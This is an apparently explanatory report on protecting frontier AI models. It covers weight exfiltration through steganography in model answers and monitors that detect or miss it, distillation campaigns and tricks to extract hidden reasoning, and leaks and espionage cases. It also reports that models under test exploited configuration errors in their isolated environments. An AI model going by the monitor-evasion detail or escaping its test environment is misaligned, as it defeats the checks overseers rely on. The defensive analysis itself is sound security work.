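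An intruder with administrator's rights could raise a transfer limit set only in software, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4. But a hardware limit also slows the company's own staff, who would need two and a half years to send a new model to another data centre at 100 kilobits a second. The company therefore needs a faster route for approved transfers, such as a separate link that opens only with two-party approval, and an intruder will look for that route first.

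### Why a serving cluster cannot be sealed

A training cluster can work under a tight limit on outgoing data because it takes in far more than it needs to send out, but a cluster that serves customers must constantly send them answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, an average of about 93 megabits a second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a whole trillion-parameter model in a day. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop the service from answering its customers.

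An intruder who controls a server running the model could hide weights in the model's answers and have an accomplice collect them as a customer. A simple filter can catch long strings of numbers, but steganography, or hiding data inside something that looks innocent, is much harder to detect. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random from several likely ones. A compromised server could let the stolen data decide some of those choices, and the answer would still read normally.

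### Checking answers against a trusted copy

The defence proposed by Rinberg and colleagues works because a computer can repeat its "random" choices. The software calculates them from a starting number called a seed, so the same model should give the same answer when the prompt and seed are the same.

The server that customers connect to records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server, which has a trusted copy of the model and its code, recalculates a secretly chosen sample of the answers. If the recalculated tokens differ too much from those the customer received, the security team investigates.

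Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. The verification server already has the full text and can process every token at once, while a serving machine has to produce tokens one by one, which typically uses its chips three to five times less efficiently. The company can also check only a sample. At an average of 2 kilobytes per answer, a terabyte a day is 500 million answers. If 1% of them contained hidden data, a check of one answer in 5,000 would include about 1,000 answers with hidden data each day.

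The difficulty is that even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the number of requests a chip is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left more than one possible choice for only about 2% of tokens.

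A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide his data among choices that the checker would accept as honest. If it would accept only one token at some point in the answer, he can send nothing there. If it would accept two, he can send one bit, and if it would accept eight, he can send three. The most he can hide in an answer is therefore

log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|Aₙ| bits,

where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens the checker would accept at position t, and n is the length of the answer. This ceiling holds however cleverly he encodes the data.

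To decide what to accept, the checker estimates how likely an honest server using that seed would be to produce each token. It labels a token safe if the estimate is high enough. Otherwise, it labels the token "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few choices and "dangerous" if the model ranked it lower. With a cutoff of eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits. A dangerous one could carry about 17 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

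Rinberg and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut this to about 20 days.

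The study gives two very different false-alarm rates, under 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. If these are rates per token, checking 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would produce up to 500,000 false flags at the first rate and about 5,000 at the second. A security team might be able to sort 5,000 a day with software, but it would probably start ignoring half a million.

A company can further limit how much a thief can send by keeping the seed from the accomplice. Under some additional conditions, a thief who can use only the 2% of tokens that are open to change, with two choices at each, can send about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. At that rate, sending out the trillion-parameter model would take more than four years. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified calculation because a thief might find prompts that produce many more near-ties. The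 company would also have to stop customers from choosing their own seeds, which some do to get repeatable results.

The method assumes that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, can't alter the records and hasn't taken over the verification server. That server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has one more copy to protect. The tests left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft text for the large one to check.

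### Slow leaks that pass the check

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many flagged tokens should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the strictest rule, which sets off an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous. It raised an alarm in every honest series of 250 answers and in none of the series where an intruder who did not know the seed had hidden data. The checker labelled the intruder's tokens only suspicious because they were among the model's top choices, while rounding differences on honest machines occasionally produced a token that it labelled dangerous.

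They instead propose keeping a running score that starts at 1, rises after an answer with a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain, and falls after any other answer. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 5.5 after each of those answers and by 0.5 after each of the others. The average multiplier on honest traffic is then 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If hidden data raised the share of mismatched answers to half, the score would typically pass the alarm threshold of 200 after about 11 answers.

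The chance that honest traffic will push the score to 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rate, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. In their tests on four models, the monitor caught every series from the intruder who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

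An intruder who knows the seed can better evade the monitor by hiding data only where honest machines often disagree. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the monitor still caught every series that leaked 0.026 bits per token. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest copies of that model disagreed more often.

At 0.030 bits per token, a 500-token answer carries about 15 bits of stolen data. Even if all 500 million daily answers carried that much, stealing the trillion-parameter model would take almost three years, or three and a half months after tenfold compression. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 17 answers. This kind of monitoring protects small secrets poorly, so a developer should keep long-lived keys off its serving machines.

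The monitor might have caught some of the leaks it missed if it had checked more than 250 answers. But the company would have to measure the honest rate again whenever it changed the model or the serving software, or customers started asking different kinds of questions. Keri Warr of Anthropic helped write both studies, which suggests that Anthropic is interested in the method, but not that it checks live traffic this way.

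### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Most machines in a cluster never need to connect to unfamiliar servers, so the company can block all their outgoing connections except those to an approved list of destinations. Malware on one of these machines then can't easily send files to the attacker or receive instructions. The back door in the axios package, for example, would have been much less useful on a machine that could not reach the attacker's server.

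Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default as part of its 2026 security effort. It also began logging more activity on each machine, which gives its staff a better chance of noticing intruders while a limit on outgoing data slows them down.

If a list of approved destinations includes a large cloud storage service, a thief may be able to open an account there and send the weights to it. The rule therefore has to specify the company's own account as well as the service. Configuration mistakes are another risk. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed recent tests of its models and found that the models had used several configuration errors in its isolated environments. None had led to a compromise of outside systems, but an intruder could look for the same kind of error.

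Default blocking slows engineers down, because they need approval for each new package source, dataset or outside service. They may ask for broad exceptions to avoid repeated requests, so someone has to remove exceptions that nobody uses any more.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption at rest, which protects stored files, causes little slowdown because modern processors have dedicated circuits for it. But servers can't load the model if the system that supplies the keys fails, and the weights are exposed again once a server decrypts them.

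Confidential computing is meant to close that gap with a protected area in the hardware. Before any weights enter it, the chip sends a signed report describing the software it is running, a step called attestation. The developer's key system releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. An administrator who has installed a modified program to copy the weights therefore does not get the key.

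The approved software can have flaws, and an intruder who exploits one is already inside the protected area. The intruder could also hide data in the model's answers, which have to leave that area to reach customers. Attestation depends on the chipmaker keeping its signing keys secret, because anyone who stole one could forge a report.

Someone with physical access may also be able to attack the chips directly or learn secrets from their timing and power use. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas of ordinary processors in these ways. The team drafting an SL5 standard found that commercial AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks, so a developer still has to guard the building.

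Confidential computing slows a model down because the machine has to encrypt data as it moves between chips. The slowdown depends on the hardware and on how much data moves, so a very large model spread over many chips may slow down the most. Engineers also take longer to find faults because they can't freely inspect the protected memory.

### Air gaps

RAND's SL5 requires an air gap, a complete separation from outside networks, for all weights except the copies used to serve customers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest largely isolating the verification server as well, because it doesn't have to respond quickly. It could receive records over a secure channel that opens only at certain times.

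The main drawback of keeping weights on a network with no outside connection is inconvenience. Staff have to carry software updates in and results out, and outside specialists can't fix faults remotely. A one-way link, whose hardware lets data travel only inwards, saves staff from carrying updates in, but the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact.

The drives that staff carry across the air gap can also bring in malware. Investigators believe that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached isolated machines on USB drives. A company therefore has to scan every drive on the way in and account for each one on the way out.

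### Data centres and tampered hardware

A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second can store a trillion-parameter model in about 17 minutes, and limits on outbound network traffic would not slow it down. Developers therefore need to control physical access to the machines. They can lock the racks, disable unused ports, escort visiting technicians and search people for storage devices when they leave. These rules slow repairs, and one failed part may leave an expensive cluster idle while a technician waits for an escort.

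Someone could also tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre or while it is away for repair, by adding a small component or changing the firmware, the built-in software that starts a device. The company can have machines verify their firmware's signature every time they start, and can open a sample of new servers to compare them with a trusted one. These inspections delay installation and would probably miss a change inside a chip.

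Many servers also contain a small management computer that lets administrators control them remotely, even when the main machine is off. Developers can put these management computers on a separate network. If the equipment that blocks outgoing traffic comes from a different manufacturer than the servers, someone who tampered with a server would also have to get past that equipment to send anything out.

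### Barriers inside the office

Offices rarely contain a full copy of the weights, but people discuss unpublished research and security plans there. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report of November 2026, writes that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make it harder for an employee to wander into a sensitive meeting, but they also reduce casual conversations between teams.

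### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches rooms for surveillance equipment found a recording device in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI said the device used advanced encryption and could send data without anyone noticing, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

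On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, and the company fired him the same day. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced that he was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

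Prosecutors say security cameras showed Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to attend meetings there. He had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where senior leaders sat. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building and hiding an audio recorder. On 5 October, after OpenAI found the device, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. Around the same day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*.

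There is stronger evidence of what he recorded than of why he did it. Investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), prosecutors said he had labelled the files by date and content, made transcripts with AI and uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, a storage service. They also said many of the recorded meetings may have involved trade secrets.

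The alleged link to the Saudi government rests mainly on Alfozan's contacts. Prosecutors said he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They said he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and baby to leave the United States the day after his arrest. His lawyers pointed out that he was applying for US citizenship and had an interview in November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They deny he has covert ties to the Saudi government.

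In a court filing that month, prosecutors left open whether he had wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, although one prosecutor also said the engineer's computer contained trade-secret material. These statements are compatible, since an employee may have confidential files for legitimate reasons. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

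According to Constantin's summary, the Financial Times report includes the device among cases that have made technology companies worry about state espionage. That worry is understandable, but public evidence has not yet confirmed that this was state espionage. The indictment covers only the interception of conversations. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

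OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. The limits on outgoing network traffic would not have protected those meetings, because an hour of recorded speech makes a small file and a recorder may not use the company's network at all.

The search team found the hidden device within days of his asking a chatbot how to build it, which is a good argument for regular sweeps. But he began asking on 24 September, and prosecutors describe recordings from throughout that month. If both accounts are right, he may have made the earlier recordings with another device, perhaps an ordinary phone or laptop. A developer could therefore keep personal electronics out of its most sensitive meetings, block unused ports on televisions and hide executives' room bookings from staff who don't need them. Researchers would have to leave their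 phones outside and might find it harder to check a figure or show a colleague their work.

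## Limiting the copying of a model through its public interface

By opening an account, sending a model questions and training its own model on the answers, a rival can benefit from the model without stealing its weights. This is called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

### How distillation works

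The copier sends prompts, such as programming tasks or legal questions, to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers piece by piece.

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can train the smaller model on the probabilities the larger one gave to words it didn't choose, as well as on its text, so the smaller model learns more from each example. A paying customer generally sees only the finished text and has to make up for this by collecting more examples.

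Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate training method but objects to covert, large-scale copying without permission. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company doesn't offer Claude in China.

A distiller copies a model by collecting its answers through the public interface, without breaking into the developer's systems or taking the weights. Egress limits and two-party approval don't stop this, because the developer's own servers send out every answer. The campaigns may still involve crime. Anthropic says that proxy services, which resell access to its models, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from other companies.

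It is less clear whether the copying itself is theft. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that discussions of distillation often assume it is a form of theft. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers, but breaking a supplier's terms of use is usually a contract dispute.

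### What a copy can and cannot reproduce

A student model can learn anything that the teacher model's answers reveal. Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer, because these show the student how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself.

Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved models using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. It gave no figures for these results, and it has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous.

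The student's size limits how much it can absorb from the teacher, and it can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. The teacher's answers also reveal little about how the developer trained it, so distillation is a poor way to get algorithmic secrets. But companies can add their own research to what they copy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that Chinese companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us", reported in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), would be plausible if they did nothing else. Some companies also use the teacher for engineering work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude in research on model designs, and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, had it score and filter training data.

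The teacher's safeguards are much less likely to carry over. Some are filters that run outside the model, and the student will learn to refuse dangerous requests only if the copied exchanges include refusals. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but by September it was saying that safeguards don't transfer at all. The earlier wording is easier to defend, since a company that distils a model can add its own safeguards.

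### The American accusations

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it was happening "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

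Being aware of a campaign does not mean ordering or paying for it. US intelligence reports conventionally use "likely" for a probability of about 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they had considerable doubt even about awareness.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies don't explain this. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they make the lists weak evidence of which American models contributed to which Chinese ones.

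Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026, and it gives counts for five of them. The table also shows daily averages calculated from those counts.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
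| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In its February report, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges from three companies. The increase is large, but it may partly reflect better detection, and the two reports cover different companies and periods.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one exchange per account every 100 seconds. Anthropic says Alibaba used these exchanges to collect Claude's reasoning and then trained three versions of its Qwen models on it.

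The number of exchanges with a model can differ from the number of answers copied from it. Anthropic counted 3 million exchanges by Zhipu over ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies as if their own models had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these replies for training, so it may have used the rest only to answer customers.

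Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed some users' requests to Claude, which also gave Anthropic, an American company, a view of some sensitive Chinese and Russian work. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought he was giving surveillance footage of a tracked person to Moonshot's model, but Moonshot sent it to Claude. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

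Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts because only Anthropic has the logs behind them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and would benefit from action against them. The government advisory supports Anthropic's general claim. Like Anthropic, it names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies, so the advisory is weaker support than a separate investigation would be.

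### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It said US companies' own reports showed those companies extensively distil Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

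The ministry's reply is a better defence of distillation in general than of these campaigns. It is right that distillation is common, and it is reasonable to ask why three security agencies are defending companies' terms of use. But its comparison ignores whether the developer gave permission. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids this use of Claude. The ministry also complained that American companies' geographical restrictions were unfair, but it didn't mention the proxy accounts used to get round them.

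### Identity checks

A developer can verify customers' identities before giving them access. Anthropic checks identities when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists stronger identity checks among the agencies' recommendations.

An identity check doesn't stop a distiller who uses a key stolen from a company that has already passed the check. A distiller can also hide behind another business. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it, apparently to collect other people's conversations with American models. SenseTime bought saved conversations from vendors for part of its training data, so it didn't need accounts for that part.

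Identity checks also take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. A student or a small company may not want to hand over a passport to try a chatbot. The developer also has to protect the identity documents it collects.

### Finding pooled accounts

Distillers spread their requests over many accounts to stay under each one's limits, so the developer has to look for accounts that behave like parts of one operation. Help Net Security's summary of the advisory lists signs such as nonstop use, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all instead of banning them one at a time.

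None of these signs proves distillation. A software company's AI agents may also work through the night, and proxy services carry requests from ordinary users as well as AI companies. Banning one pool of accounts may have little effect. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Detection also has to catch almost all of an attacker's traffic, because roughly 10,000 transcripts can be enough for a successful attack by Anthropic's definition. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's traffic at its peak, about 30,000 exchanges a day would still have got through. Even if each transcript took ten exchanges, Alibaba would have passed 10,000 transcripts in four days. Blocking makes distillation slower and more expensive, but the developer also has to make each answer less useful for training.

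The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share signs of copying with each other, because a campaign spread across several services may look small to each. Anthropic's account of Zhipu's behaviour supports this advice. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which it considered less well protected. But sharing customer data between competitors raises privacy problems, and the developer with the weakest defences would benefit most.

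### Hiding the model's reasoning

Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, it also began rewriting connector text, which is the text a model writes between steps when it uses tools. According to ai.rud.is, a smaller Claude model replaces connector text of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

Anthropic tested both measures by training models on protected transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the gains from this training in coding and hacking tests, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to defeat them.

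Distillers have been trying to extract Claude's reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for doing so. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to recover the full reasoning from the coded references that Claude returns in its place. Anthropic has since restricted how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1, because such edits are a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

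OpenAI has had a similar problem. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported on 26 October that the security company Xint had found a flaw in compaction, a process that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. Xint's researchers demonstrated that the flaw let them move reasoning traces between models, which could have made distillation cheaper, though the possible saving is an estimate. Hidden reasoning is hard to protect because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. The service therefore has to carry that reasoning from one request to the next, and each feature that does so can leak it.

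Summaries also make the model harder for honest customers to supervise. thezvi, who supports measures against distillation, points out that users lose sight of what the model is doing. A programmer who wants to know why an AI agent deleted a file may learn less from a summary than from the model's original reasoning.

### Weaker or altered answers

If a developer bans an account, the distiller knows at once and can switch to another. The agencies therefore recommend that developers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. Developers can limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style of answers and the route to correct information, or pass requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. Another method, differential privacy, adds controlled noise to the answers. More noise makes copying harder but the answers less accurate.

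Even a good detector would often flag honest customers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than 90% of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers.

An honest customer who is secretly given weakened answers may rely on them without knowing, whereas one who loses an account can appeal. Distillers are more likely to notice, because the agencies say they test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. The agencies also say distillers automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. They advise developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model, but this doesn't help ordinary customers.

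Anthropic has been more open about distillation than the agencies recommend. Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Fable's filters flag a request as distillation in Anthropic's consumer apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. But Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent measure of this kind.

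A switch that users can see warns anyone distilling the model, but it also lets an honest customer rephrase the question or complain. Silent changes are easier to justify once the developer has strong evidence against a particular organisation. Even then, the answers should stay correct, because the real owner of a stolen key may still be using it.

The most reliable defence is to keep a model off the public interface. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. However, ai.rud.is reports that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more filters. Holding back Mythos therefore mainly protects the abilities that Fable's filters block. The agencies say Moonshot has already used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model.

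### Whether closing this route encourages theft of weights

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that defences against distillation could make stealing the weights more attractive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frontier model's abilities are worth 100 to a state, and its companies can get 70 of that through distillation. Stealing the weights would then add only 30, so a theft that cost 50 wouldn't be worthwhile. If better defences cut the gain from distillation to 20, the same theft would add 80, which is more than it cost.

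This assumes that distillers and thieves have the same goals and can use either method. An AI company that buys access through a proxy service may not have hackers who can break into a data centre. A state does, but the agencies claim only that the Chinese government is probably aware of distillation, which doesn't show that it would send its intelligence services to steal weights for these companies. A state that wants a model it can run immediately, without the developer's safeguards, has a reason to steal the weights even if distillation is easy.

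No distiller is publicly known to have turned to weight theft after a developer blocked it. Zhipu switched to less protected models, and Alibaba used more accounts. Both options are cheaper and safer than a break-in, and will remain available as long as some developers have weak defences or vendors sell saved conversations. In the near term, tighter checks seem more likely to increase demand for stolen API keys, which would harm the developer's customers before it endangered the weights.

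Anthropic's argument would matter more if every frontier developer blocked distillation at about the same time. Even then, it would be a poor reason not to block it, because a developer would be giving away capability every day to make a possible theft of its weights less likely. But a developer that expects its defences against distillation to succeed should strengthen the protection of its weights first, since that can take years, while it can change the filters on its public interface in weeks.

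## Preventing leaks and responding to a breach

A developer can also lose secrets without anyone attacking it. News reports use the word "leak" for three events: a company publishes something by mistake, an employee discloses something without permission, or an intruder posts stolen files online. Checks before each release can prevent mistakes, but they won't stop an employee who wants to talk. If an intruder posts files, the company has to find out how the intruder got in and whether the files are genuine, since thieves may exaggerate what they have or mix in old material.

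### The Claude Mythos drafts

On 26 March 2026 the magazine Fortune told Anthropic that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog were open to anyone on the internet. Anthropic kept its website's text and pictures in a content management system (CMS), software for editing and publishing web pages. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the system made every file public unless someone marked it private, so people who knew how to query it could retrieve unpublished drafts. Anthropic confirmed the exposure, removed public access to the files and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration".

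One draft announced Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered to selected partners the following month. According to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training the model, which it called "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It planned to offer the model to a small group of customers first. Another file described a private retreat for European chief executives at a manor hotel in the English countryside, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend.

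A foreign service could have learned from these files that the finished weights of an unusually capable hacking model existed and that outside customers would soon have access to it. That would have helped the service decide what to steal and whom to approach. It could also have planned surveillance of the retreat or sent an executive a convincing invitation. Two researchers found the documents separately, so a spy could have found them too. But nothing Nolan described would have let anyone into Anthropic's network, and the company itself announced the model within weeks.

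The simplest safeguard would have been to make new files private by default. An employee who forgot to change the setting would then have delayed a blog post instead of exposing it. Anthropic could also have run a daily test that requested files from the website's system without signing in and raised an alarm if it received any unpublished ones. It could have kept drafts about a secret model out of that system until launch day.

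### The Claude Code source

Five days later, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had published the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code, on npm. Companies usually release such programs in a compressed, hard-to-read form. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a file that programmers use to recover the original code when debugging. Trend Micro (2026) reported that the file was 59.8 megabytes and contained about 512,000 lines of code.

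Anthropic confirmed the leak and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The code included no model weights, and Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. People had made more than 40,000 copies of the code by the time the company withdrew the package, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

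Readers of the code found about 40 tools with separate permission checks, several unreleased features and the internal code names of models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). They also found a feature meant to stop Claude from mentioning those code names when it contributes to public projects. A foreign intelligence service could look for gaps in the permission checks before attacking programmers who use Claude Code. It could also pose as a colleague by mentioning a real code name in a message to an Anthropic employee.

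Some commenters quoted by InfoQ thought the leak did little damage, because anyone could already read the compressed code and the instructions Claude Code gives the model. A skilled intelligence service could have worked through the compressed code, so the leak probably just saved it time. But the original names and comments in the leaked code make the design much easier to follow, and competitors may have gained more from them than spies did.

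Anthropic built the program with a tool that creates source maps unless someone turns them off. Any of three ordinary checks could have kept the file out: a rule to exclude source maps, a list of the files allowed in the package, or a trial run that shows what the package will contain. The list is the safest because it keeps out files that nobody thought to exclude. InfoQ also reported that the source map pointed to a full copy of the code that anyone could download from Anthropic's cloud storage. Checking only the package would have left that copy exposed.

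Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025 and fixed it, but the problem came back, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026). An automatic test that rejects any release containing a source map would have caught the repeat. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, its normal safeguards let the file through, which is a more serious problem than one person bypassing them.

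### Dividing information between teams

Employees can disclose secrets without meaning to. In one OpenAI training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

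Developers also limit how much each person learns, because training can't make people forget what they know. By 2025 OpenAI was using "information tenting", under which employees working on its o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project (The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies start at level 2 by sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3 the company sets up formal compartments, with code words, lists of authorised people and monitoring of information that moves between them. At level 4 it encrypts each compartment separately, reviews what staff publish and plants false details so that it can trace a leak to its source.

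The separation that protects a company's secrets also hinders its research. Suppose 100 researchers know all 12 of a company's secret methods. If the company splits them into four groups of 25, each with three methods, a spy who recruits one researcher gets three methods instead of 12. But the number of pairs who can discuss their work freely falls by about three quarters, from 4,950 to 1,200. In some of the lost conversations, a researcher would have spotted another team's mistake. This kind of separation, called tenting at OpenAI, frustrated some teams there and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

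Compartments also work poorly if the company's software doesn't enforce them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work (NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

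Internal AI assistants can also expose restricted information by answering from documents that the user can't open. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recording device at OpenAI, allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which officials would probably meet Saudi ministers. Developers can limit these tools to searching files that the user is allowed to read.

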